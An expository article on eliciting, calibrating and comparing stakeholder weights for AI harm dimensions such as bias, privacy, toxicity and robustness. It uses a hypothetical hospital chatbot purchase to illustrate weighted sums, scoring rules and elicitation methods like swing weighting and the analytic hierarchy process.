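# Eliciting and pooling calibrated judgments about which AI harms matter most

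## What is being asked, and why the weights matter

An AI system can cause many kinds of harm, and the organizations that build, buy or regulate one rarely have the money to guard against all of them equally, so they have to decide how much each kind counts. A *weighting* expresses that decision as a list of non-negative numbers, one for each kind of harm, that sum to 1 and represent relative importance. *Elicitation* is a planned procedure for turning people's judgments into such numbers. Most of its methods long predate chatbots and come from decision analysis and the psychology of judgment.

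Organizations ask people because data on AI harms are sparse. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define AI risk as the likelihood of harmful events combined with the severity of their outcomes. They attribute much of the uncertainty to a lack of historical data, outsiders' lack of access to the models, and training methods that leave even the developers without a blueprint of their own systems. Better data would help a lot with estimating likelihood but less with setting the weights, because a hospital can't work out from incident counts how many leaked records are as bad as one sick patient wrongly told to stay at home.

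An organization needs weights when it cannot address every harm fully. A company with two testers and a month, for example, can test thoroughly for leaks of personal data or for unequal treatment, and its choice gives one more weight than the other. Choosing between models also requires weights, because candidates tend to fail in different ways, and a buyer who rejects one model for its bias may get a different bias in another. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) compared three Chinese language models on medical tasks. Baichuan was more likely than Qwen or Ernie to underrepresent ethnic minorities when it wrote teaching cases, while Qwen suggested lower pain medication needs for women.

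The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm, had reached incident number 1697 by September 2026. No regulator could investigate all of these incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* is a scale for rating them, with 13 categories of harm and five levels in each, from negligible to catastrophic. An investigator can use it to put a catastrophic financial loss ahead of a small one, but the severity levels alone don't determine whether a financial loss should go ahead of a psychological harm at the same level. That depends on how much weight each category gets, and treating the two harms the same means giving their categories equal weight.

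### Four harm dimensions

A *harm dimension* is a category of AI harm or failure that someone scores separately. Bias, privacy, toxicity and robustness are enough for most purposes here.

Bias is unequal treatment of people because of race, gender, income or a similar characteristic. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who wrote up each of 1,000 emergency department cases with 32 different patient identities, keeping the clinical facts the same. They ran the cases through nine language models and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients, and urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for cases labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. Researchers commonly measure bias this way, by keeping the case fixed,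 changing the patient's identity and recording how much the rate of each recommendation changes.

Privacy fails when a system obtains, leaks or correctly infers sensitive information it should not pass on. For example, a patient might ask a chatbot to explain a clinic letter and get a reply that includes another patient's medication list. Testers usually measure such failures by picking records the system has seen, trying a fixed number of prompts designed to extract them, and reporting the share of attempts that succeed.

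Toxicity is the exposure of users to abusive, violent or otherwise harmful content. The category is wider than it sounds. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, include hate speech and profanity in it, and also advice that encourages harmful action. So a chatbot that congratulates a patient on three days without food, and offers tips for a fourth, has produced toxic content in a perfectly friendly tone. The common measurement is to send a fixed set of provoking prompts, run the replies through an automatic classifier, and report the share that it flags. (A classifier trained mostly on insults might well miss the friendly reply about fasting.)

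Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions vary. A chatbot is not robust if it correctly warns a patient on the blood thinner warfarin against taking ibuprofen, but says ibuprofen is safe when the patient misspells "warfarin". Testers measure robustness by comparing accuracy on a clean set of questions with accuracy on the same questions after rewording them or adding typing errors or irrelevant detail.

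Robustness differs from the others because it is a good property whose absence is not itself an injury. The bleeding is what hurts the patient on warfarin. Touzet and colleagues separate a *hazard*, the source of a risk, from a *harm*, the adverse outcome that occurs, and poor robustness is a hazard. This makes robustness hard to weight. A clinician may picture a bleeding patient while a lawyer pictures a claim for damages, and their numbers will differ even if they agree about both outcomes. The same defect can also be counted twice. If misspelled questions make the chatbot leak records, that can lower both the robustness score and the privacy score.

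The other three are not pure harms either. A toxic reply that nobody reads injures nobody, and every score from a laboratory test measures a hazard at best. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that tests of what models can do are inputs to an estimate of risk and cannot replace one. Still, "privacy" and "bias" at least indicate the kind of injury, while for "robustness" the panel has to imagine one.

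### The hospital and its panel

The numerical examples use an imaginary hospital that has to choose between two models for a chatbot that will answer patients' questions about symptoms, medicines and appointments. To set the weights on the four harm dimensions, the hospital has assembled a panel of twelve: four clinicians, four patients, two security staff and two lawyers.

Real hospitals face this choice. Hartford HealthCare, a health system in Connecticut, has a chatbot called PatientGPT that can inform patients, triage them and route them to a virtual visit, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). HealthTech (2026) reported that the health system planned to invite more than a million adult patients to try the tool by the end of 2026. Hartford HealthCare told the trade publication HealthLeaders that its governance of AI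 tools includes clinical, legal, compliance, information technology, quality, safety and cybersecurity staff, a list that does not mention patients. The imaginary panel does include patients, for a reason involving two different roles.

A *stakeholder* is anyone with a claim to be heard on the weights, including users and affected people. An *expert* is someone the organizers ask for factual judgments because of relevant knowledge. The same person is often both. A nurse answers as an expert when the hospital asks how often patients misread dosage instructions, and as a stakeholder when it asks whether misread dosages should count for more than leaked records. A patient with no medical training has just as good a claim to answer the second question.

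A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes what someone believes, and how firmly, before new evidence arrives. A security officer who thinks the chatbot will leak something in about 1 of every 1,000 attacks, and would be surprised by more than 5, holds a prior about a fact. The hospital can also be unsure about the weights. If it thinks privacy should get a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, probably near 0.3, it can record that uncertainty as a prior over weightings, which a single weighting would leave out.

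### The weighted sum

The usual way to put weights to work is the weighted sum. With *n* harm dimensions, a model's overall score is

S = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + ... + wn·sn

where s1 is the model's score on the first dimension, w1 is the weight of that dimension, and so on down the list. The hospital scores every dimension from 0 to 100 with higher numbers better, so a high score on bias means little bias. To get there it has to convert the raw test results. For privacy it sets 100 at no successful leaks and 0 at 20 successful leaks per 1,000 attempts. Model A leaked 8 times per 1,000 and gets 60; Model B leaked twice and gets 90. Suppose that the clinicians and the security staff each settle on a weighting.

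| Harm dimension | Model A | Model B | Clinicians' weights | Security staff's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 80 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Privacy | 60 | 90 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 85 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Robustness | 85 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With the clinicians' weights, Model A scores 0.25·80 + 0.15·60 + 0.10·90 + 0.50·85 = 80.5, and Model B scores 72. With the security staff's weights, Model A drops to 71 and Model B rises to 81, so the two groups would buy different products even though they accept the same test results.

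Smaller disagreements about the weights can also change which model wins. With equal weights of 0.25, Model A wins by 78.75 to 76.25. If the hospital raises the weight on privacy and splits the rest evenly among the other three dimensions, the choice flips once privacy passes about 0.31. So if panel members consider 0.25 and 0.35 equally acceptable weights for privacy, they have not settled which model to buy. The weights would not matter if Model A were better on all four dimensions, because it would then win under any weighting.

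The weights also matter for the testing budget. Under the security staff's weights, a 10-point error in the privacy score changes S by 5.5 points, while the same error in the toxicity score changes it by 1 point. More testing is most useful for dimensions with both a large weight and an uncertain score. If the hospital has already measured a dimension well, more testing will reveal little, even if the weight is large.

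The formula also assumes that weights are rates of exchange. The clinicians' weights of 0.50 on robustness and 0.15 on privacy mean that they would give up a little over 3 points of privacy for 1 point of robustness, but the size of a point depends on how the hospital set its scales. If it had set the zero for privacy at 40 leaks per 1,000 instead of 20, the privacy gap between the models would have been 15 points instead of 30, and the weight at which the choice flips would have been about 0.47 instead of about 0.31. A privacy weight of 0.3 therefore means very little until someone states what 0 and 100 stand for.

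A weighted sum also lets a good score make up for a bad one, however bad, but some failures should not be offset this way. Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power and finance, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of the rest. The hospital can do the same by setting a minimum score on each dimension, rejecting any model that falls below a minimum, and using weights only to compare the models that remain.

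### Where the list of harms comes from

Weighting harms requires a list of them. Many organizations start from a published one, and the largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that gathers categories of AI risk from other people's lists. Its first version, in August 2024, had about 770 categories from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Slattery and colleagues, who built it, now count 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They sorted these into seven domains and 24 subdomains by revising an existing classification until it fit what they had found.

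The hospital's four dimensions all fit in the taxonomy. Privacy and robustness correspond to one subdomain each. Bias covers two subdomains, unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups, and toxicity is a third in the same domain. A panel that weights the seven domains therefore gives bias and toxicity a single combined weight, whereas the hospital's panel weights them separately. This matters because people tend to give a category more total weight when it is split.

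Slattery and colleagues do not offer the repository as a ranking. They could not capture how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact, and they say that later work should. In an earlier tally of 65 documents, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, in the preprint *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), found unfair discrimination in 63 percent of the documents, leaks and inferences of private information in 59 percent, lack of capability or robustness in 56 percent and toxic content in 33 percent. These percentages measure how often people who write about AI risk choose to cover each harm, not how important it is. The average document in the current collection covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so most published lists omit most of the concerns that others raise.

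The risks a source lists may depend on who writes it. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared three sources: the risks that developers mention in the documentation of models on the sharing site Hugging Face, the risks that researchers had contributed to the MIT repository (967 at the time), and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database. They sorted all three into the repository's domains, using a language model for much of the sorting. The results for four of the domains follow.

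| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

An organization that turned these shares into weights would give privacy and security 0.03, 0.12 or 0.08, depending on whose list it used. None of the columns is reliable enough to use that way. The developers' figures count duplicates, and 96 percent of the risk sections that Rao and colleagues collected were exact copies of others. The incident figures are based on news reports, which favor sudden, visible failures over slow ones. None of the three sources shows what end users or affected communities would have listed, as Rao and colleagues note.

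*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026), an opinion piece, goes further. It argues that supposedly objective risk results from human choices about what to name, measure and address, and that technical vocabulary makes those choices seem more authoritative than they are. This may not hold for every risk, since a leaked record is a fact whatever people call it, but it can still hold for lists of risks. Even a shared word can hide a choice about what it covers. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" may refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, so the hospital's lawyers and its security staff could agree on a weight for privacy while meaning different things by it.

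The hospital's own list also has gaps. It has no dimension for false or misleading information, an obvious worry with a medical chatbot, so wrong answers will count only to the extent that the robustness tests catch them. It also has no dimension for overreliance, such as when a patient with chest pain keeps typing instead of calling an ambulance. The weighted sum gives any harm not on the list a weight of zero, and the twelve panel members won't be asked about it unless one of them asks why it is missing.

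## What it can mean for a weighting to be calibrated

A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 70 percent if it rains on 70 percent of the days given that chance of rain. *Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities someone states and how often the things they describe turn out to be true. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) define it for a person answering questions as the requirement that, in the long run, the proportion of correct answers among those given a certain probability should equal that probability. One dry day is therefore almost no evidence about a forecaster's calibration.

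For ranges, the matching measure is *coverage*, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. Suppose the hospital's security officer gives 90 percent intervals for 20 quantities, such as the number of leaks next month. About 18 of the intervals should contain the true value. If only 11 do, coverage is 55 percent and the intervals are too narrow.

People become calibrated more easily when they find out how earlier forecasts went. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, review theorems about people whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. Such a person can always expect to be calibrated if they learn the outcome of each event before judging the next. Without that feedback, they can expect this only under further conditions. A panel that judges AI harms in one afternoon gets no such feedback.

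### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose the chatbot leaks a record in 5 of its first 10 months. A lawyer who forecasts 0.5 every month is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone. A nurse who says 0.8 for five of the months, four of which bring a leak, and 0.2 for the other five, one of which does, is also perfectly calibrated, and the hospital can use her forecasts to decide when to worry. Statisticians call this quality sharpness. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) repeats a standard goal, which is to make forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

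A scoring rule combines both qualities in one number. The Brier score is the penalty (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the nurse says 0.8 and the lawyer says 0.6 before a month with a leak, the nurse's penalty is 0.04 and the lawyer's is 0.16. Without a leak, the nurse's penalty would have been 0.64 and the lawyer's 0.36. Over the ten months above, the average penalty is 0.25 for the lawyer's constant 0.5 and 0.16 for the nurse's forecasts.

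The Brier score also gives people no reason to shade their answers. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule *proper* if reporting one's true belief gives the lowest expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Someone who believes q and reports p expects a Brier penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

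The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is p = q. Honest reporting doesn't minimize the expected penalty if the penalty is the absolute difference between p and y, though that rule looks just as reasonable. Under it, a person who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

Being proper doesn't settle which rule to use. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so organizers should pick one before they see the answers. (Cooke's classical model, a method for weighting experts by their track record, has its own score, which also rewards calibration and narrow intervals together.)

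### Splitting a weight into fact and value

None of this applies directly to a weight. The nurse's 0.8 gets its score when the chatbot leaks a record or doesn't, but no event next year can match or contradict the security staff's weight of 0.55 on privacy. The weight combines a factual estimate of how often privacy failures will happen with a value judgment about how bad each one is, and events can check only the estimate. A simple formula separates them:

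w_i = r_i·v_i / Σ r_j·v_j

Here r_i is the expected number of harmful events on dimension i over some period, v_i is the badness of one such event, and the sum runs over all the dimensions. The unit of badness doesn't matter, since doubling every v_i doesn't change the weights.

Suppose the hospital worries only about privacy and bias, and expects 20 leaks and 4 biased decisions in a year. If a leak has badness 1 and a biased decision has badness 5, each dimension contributes 20 and gets a weight of 0.5. If the right number of leaks turns out to be 60, the weights should have been 0.75 for privacy and 0.25 for bias, even though nobody has changed their mind about how bad a leak is. With 20 leaks, a patient who thinks a biased decision is 15 times as bad as a leak would give privacy a weight of 0.25 and bias 0.75, and no count of leaks could show that the patient is mistaken about how bad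 each harm is.

Two people can also agree on the weights while disagreeing about how often each harm will happen and how bad it is. A lawyer who expects 5 leaks of badness 4 and 20 biased decisions of badness 1 arrives at weights of 0.5 each, the same as the hospital. If the year then brings 20 leaks and 4 biased decisions, the hospital's weights don't change, but the lawyer's weight on privacy rises to 80/84, or about 0.95. Recording r and v separately lets an organization anticipate this divergence, which it could not do from the final weights alone, and also lets it pool r and v separately.

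For the result to fit the weighted sum, r_i has to be the number of harmful events expected from a model that scores 0, because a score of 100 on the hospital's scales means no harmful events. Model A scores 60 on privacy, so it should produce 40 percent as many leaks as a model that scores 0, which is 8 a year if r_i is 20. If the hospital buys Model A and counts 24 leaks in a year, the corrected r_i is 60. This relies on two disputable assumptions, that leaks in use rise in proportion to leaks in testing and that 60 leaks are exactly three times as bad as 20.

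### Checking weights against incident counts

Even a perfect count of later incidents, the obvious check on a weighting, would test only the r's, and public counts of AI incidents are far from perfect. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often that use does harm.

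One of Mengesha and colleagues' cases concerns chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm when US users turn to them for support. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using figures from OpenAI and estimates of chatbot use, Mengesha and colleagues put the actual number of such conversations at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought this kind of support tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60 percent to a third. Database entries therefore rose sixfold while the failure became less common per conversation. The estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. But even if the estimates are ten times too high, the database recorded only about one in 30,000 of these failures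 in 2025.

Underreporting distorts the weights when some harms come to light more easily than others, as they do by a wide margin. The weights depend only on proportions, so a database that caught one incident in a thousand of every kind would still give the right ones. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the news reports behind the AI Incident Database miss slow harms and favor surprising and controversial ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists growing dependence on a chatbot among the slow harms that go underreported. People also conceal some harms, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes of unsanctioned AI use at work. The hospital would see the same imbalance, because a patient who receives someone else's medication list knows that something went wrong, but one who gets less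 urgent advice because of her race has nothing to compare it with.

The resulting uncertainty can be large. Suppose 6 leaks come to light, and the hospital thinks that between 10 and 50 percent of leaks do. The true number is then between 12 and 60. With 4 biased decisions of badness 5, the weight on privacy could be between 0.375 and 0.75. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) makes the general point that the bounds on a true difference in harm rates widen as the unreported fraction grows.

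Better methods help somewhat. The model in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents by a measure of exposure, corrects for reporting delays, and uses Google search trends to separate changes in risk from changes in attention. A hospital can probably do better for its own chatbot, since it has the logs and its staff can read a random sample of conversations.

Two problems would remain even with complete reporting. First, the hospital acts on its weights before it can count the harms. If it puts a large weight on privacy, spends accordingly and sees 2 leaks, the number may be low because the spending prevented others. Second, catastrophic harms can be counted only if they happen, which nobody wants. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that the events that would validate models of such risks are the ones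 the models are meant to help avoid.

### Checking weights against other people, and against the same person later

Another possible target is the view that a large representative sample would reach after careful thought. The hospital could brief 2,000 patients, ask them for weights and compare the results with the weights its four patient members gave. This would test whether the four represent patients in general. But it would only establish what patients think, and most patients may care too little about a harm, such as bias, that falls mainly on a minority.

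A bigger sample also removes only errors that point in different directions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. When a person rated two differently worded requests with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

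The less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, so recruiting more people like them would not cancel out the effect. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of requests. The wording result rests on only three pairs of equivalent requests, and the gap in ratings doesn't show which group judged better. Still, the gap fits poorly with the idea that inconsistency is random noise.

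Asking the same person again is easier. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 cases were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features reshuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. People departed from their own more frequent answer 10 to 18 percent of the time on the controversial cases, and at most 1 percent of the time on the uncontroversial cases in the larger study. This measure slightly overstates people's consistency on the controversial cases, because even someone flipping a coin would match their own more frequent answer about 60 percent of the time.

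A retest shows the hospital how precisely it can interpret its panel's weights. Suppose a clinician gives privacy a weight of 0.25 in May and 0.35 in June, and the other dimensions share the remaining weight equally. Her weights favor Model A in May and Model B in June. The change isn't necessarily an error, since she may have met a patient in between who lost a job over a leaked record. An identical answer wouldn't prove much either, because she may remember what she wrote.

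### Whether there are values to find

The clinician may not have had a privacy weight before anyone asked. In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences as they answer. His main evidence is that people give different answers to logically equivalent questions. In one experiment, 67 percent of people chose a road-safety program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programs with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally good. Their answers implied that only 4 percent would choose the program that saved more lives. A hospital panel's answers could differ in the same way, depending on whether it chooses between two models or states how many leaks are as bad as one biased decision.

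Slovic also describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between a bet with a high chance of a modest win and a bet with a low chance of a big one, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent put a higher price on the riskier one. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit such findings and got the same pattern. Later researchers made the pattern disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which a panel on AI harms offers.

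The opposing view is that people have stable values but report them with errors. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the safer bet but makes mistakes 10 percent of the time when choosing and 40 percent when naming prices. Then 90 percent will choose the safer bet but only 60 percent will price it higher, even though nobody's preference has changed. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, tested this explanation on more than 700 experiments with gambles and found that 80 to 90 percent were consistent with it.

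That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test is weak. With data linking each person's choices to the same person's valuations, and stronger assumptions about the noise, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 groupings, though the rejections could also mean that the assumptions about noise were wrong. Noise is also an unlikely explanation for the road-safety result. O'Donoghue and colleagues' most basic condition on noise is that errors never make a person more likely than not to go against their own preference. Under that condition, if 4 percent of the filled-in answers favored the program that saved more lives, then at most 8 percent of people really preferred it. Even if all of them had chosen it and everyone else had flipped a coin, only 54 percent would have picked it.

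If people have stable values, elicitation measures them, and the hospital can repeat its questions, average out the noise and refine the method until the answers converge. If people construct their values, the answers have no earlier values to match, and two well-run methods may produce different weights without either being wrong. Much then depends on whoever designs the questions. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, want designers to work as architects who build a defensible value, not as archaeologists who dig one up. Slovic writes that "Truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome."

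An experiment that Gregory and colleagues describe suggests that both views may be partly right. People compared the social cost of a death from each of 34 causes with a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The multipliers they gave were nearly identical in the two groups, with a correlation of .94 across the causes, so the dollar values they implied differed by a factor of 100. The dollar values therefore meant very little, but people seemed to have a fairly firm idea of how much worse one kind of death was than another. That is encouraging for weightings, because the formula uses only the ratios between the v's. Deaths are more familiar than chatbot failures, though, and few panel members will ever have weighed a leaked record against a biased decision.

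### Standards for the value part

Even without an outcome to check against, an organization can hold people's values to some standards. One is coherence, meaning that the answers fit together. If a clinician says that one biased decision is as bad as 5 leaks, and one leak is as bad as 2 toxic replies, then she should count one biased decision as equal to 10 toxic replies. The hospital can ask her for that last comparison directly and, if she says 3, show her the conflict and let her decide which answer to change. A weighting can be coherent without being sensible, as when someone puts all the weight on toxicity.

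The retest checks whether the weights are stable. The hospital can repeat a few questions after two weeks, in a different order, and ask for a reason whenever an answer changes. It makes sense to be strict only where a change would affect the decision. A weight that varies between 0.10 and 0.15 can be left alone if Model A wins at both values.

Insensitivity to irrelevant wording is harder to test in a small panel. Ideally, half the members would read that the chatbot leaked the records of 20 patients in 1,000, and the other half would read that it kept the records of 980 in 1,000 safe. With twelve members, the halves would differ by chance, so it is better to give each member both versions some weeks apart. The panel also has to agree on what is irrelevant. Gregory and colleagues suspect that people value a damaged habitat differently depending on who damaged it, even where the law treats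 that as irrelevant. A hospital might similarly decide that a vendor's reputation should not affect how bad the panel judges a leak to be.

The hospital's lawyers and security staff could meet all these standards and still mean different things by "privacy". Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks miss this kind of disagreement, and suggest interviewing people about how they understood the question.

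## Ways of asking for weights and the errors they cause

The hospital could ask each panel member, "How important is privacy?" The question has no definite answer, because one member may picture a single leaked appointment and another the whole patient database. The right weight also depends on where the scale starts and ends. Suppose every leak is equally bad, and the hospital moves the zero for privacy from 20 leaks per 1,000 attempts to 10. Raising the privacy score from 0 to 100 then prevents only half as many leaks, so a privacy weight of 0.28 should drop to 0.14, or about 0.16 once the hospital rescales the weights to sum to 1.

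So the hospital has to define both ends of each scale before it asks any questions. At the best end, the chatbot has no leaks, no unequal treatment, no toxic replies and no loss of accuracy when patients misspell words. At the worst end, it leaks 20 times per 1,000 attempts, its recommendations differ by 20 percentage points between groups of patients with the same symptoms, it gives toxic replies to 10 percent of provoking prompts, and misspellings lower its accuracy by 30 points.

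### Ratings, points and swings

Suppose one nurse on the panel answers in every format. In direct rating, she rates each dimension from 0 to 10, and the hospital divides each rating by the total. She gives robustness 9, privacy and bias 8 each, and toxicity 5, so her weights are 0.30, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.17. This format doesn't require trade-offs between dimensions, so someone who rates everything 9 ends up with equal weights.

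Dividing 100 points among the dimensions does force a choice, since every point given to privacy has to come from another dimension. The nurse gives robustness 40, privacy 30, bias 20 and toxicity 10.

In swing weighting, the hospital describes a chatbot that is at its worst on all four dimensions and asks her which one she would move to its best level first. She picks robustness, and that improvement gets 100 points. She would improve privacy next, and gives that 70 points because she considers it 70 percent as valuable. Bias gets 50 and toxicity 30. Dividing each score by the total of 250 gives weights of 0.40, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.12. Because the question specifies the range from worst to best, she doesn't have to guess what "important" refers to.

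In the simple multi-attribute rating technique, or SMART, the nurse ranks the improvements and instead starts scoring with the least important one, which gets 10 points. She then gives more points to each more important improvement. If she gives toxicity 10, bias 20, privacy 30 and robustness 60, her weights are 0.50 for robustness, 0.25 for privacy, 0.17 for bias and 0.08 for toxicity.

In tradeoff questions, people compare options without using the word "importance". The nurse compares two chatbots that are equally bad on bias and toxicity. One never leaks but loses 30 points of accuracy on misspelled questions. The other leaks 20 times per 1,000 attempts, and she says how small its accuracy loss must be for the two to be equally good. If she says 9 points, an improvement of 21 of the possible 30 points is worth as much to her as the whole privacy range, from 20 leaks to none, so privacy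 gets 0.7 times the weight of robustness. Two more questions of this kind determine the remaining weights.

### Comparing dimensions in pairs

The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, breaks the task into comparisons between pairs of dimensions. For each pair, the nurse says which dimension is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Four dimensions make six pairs. The hospital enters her answers in a matrix, in which each number is how many times as important the row's dimension is as the column's. Each number below the diagonal is the reciprocal of the matching number above it.

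| | Robustness | Privacy | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Privacy | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Bias | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Toxicity | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

Her answers don't quite fit together. If robustness is 2 times as important as privacy, and privacy 3 times as important as bias, robustness should be 6 times as important as bias, but she said 4. The usual way to extract one set of weights is to find the matrix's principal eigenvector, the list of weights *w* for which multiplying by the matrix *A* only rescales the list:

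A·w = λ·w

A computer can start with equal weights, multiply them by the matrix, rescale the result to sum to 1, and repeat until the weights stop changing. Here the final weights are 0.50 for robustness, 0.29 for privacy, 0.13 for bias and 0.09 for toxicity.

The multiplier λ also measures how well the answers agree. With *n* dimensions and perfectly consistent answers, λ equals *n*, and any conflict makes it larger. The consistency index is (λ − *n*)/(*n* − 1), and the consistency ratio divides this by the average index of randomly filled matrices, which is about 0.90 for four dimensions. The nurse's λ is 4.057, so her index is 0.019 and her ratio is 0.02. Saaty's rule of thumb is to reconsider the answers if the ratio exceeds 0.10. If she had accidentally reversed her comparison of robustness and toxicity, the ratio would have been about 0.7.

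The best-worst method needs fewer comparisons. The nurse names the most important dimension (the "best") and the least important (the "worst"), then compares the best with each of the others and each of the others with the worst, again from 1 to 9. That takes five comparisons instead of six for four dimensions, and 11 instead of 21 for the seven domains of the MIT repository. Suppose she says that robustness is 2 times as important as privacy, 4 times as important as bias and 8 times as important as toxicity. She also says that privacy is 4 times as important as toxicity, and bias 2 times. Weights in the proportions 8:4:2:1 fit all these answers. If she had said that privacy was 3 times as important as toxicity, no weights would fit them all. The version in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) then chooses the weights that make the largest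 mismatch with her answers as small as possible.

### Ranking only

The nurse can also skip the numbers and just put the four improvements in order. The hospital then assigns rank-order centroid weights. With *n* dimensions, the one in place *i* gets

w_i = (1/n)·(1/i + 1/(i+1) + ... + 1/n)

For four dimensions this gives 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. The formula is less arbitrary than it looks, because these are the average of all the weightings that agree with the ranking, if each is equally likely. (In technical terms, that assumption is a flat Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over weightings, restricted to one ranking.)

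| Format | Robustness | Privacy | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 100 points | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Swing weighting | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| SMART | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Analytic hierarchy process | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Best-worst method | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Ranking only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

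Model A beats Model B under all seven weightings, even though the weight on robustness ranges from 0.30 to 0.53. When real people give the weights, the format sometimes changes which option wins. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) had 407 people, mostly students, think of three jobs they might take and weight two to five features of those jobs. Each person used direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, tradeoffs and a version of the analytic hierarchy process, in random order. For 69 percent of them, the same job came first under all five formats. For the rest, the winning job depended on the format.

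### Neglect of the range

People often give an attribute nearly the same weight whatever the range of its outcomes. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied these ranges and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. Their index of range sensitivity is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that the index averaged 0.34 and ran from 0.17 to 0.75. People neglected the range more when they judged ratios of importance directly than when the researchers inferred the weights by regression.

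Monat gives a hypothetical example of how this can go wrong. A buyer who cares most about price gives it a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the cheapest car scores 10 on price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest wins easily, although it has the worst fuel economy and style and saves the buyer at most $200. The hospital would make the same mistake if it gave privacy a large weight and then scored two models 100 and 0 when they leak 2 and 3 times per 1,000 attempts.

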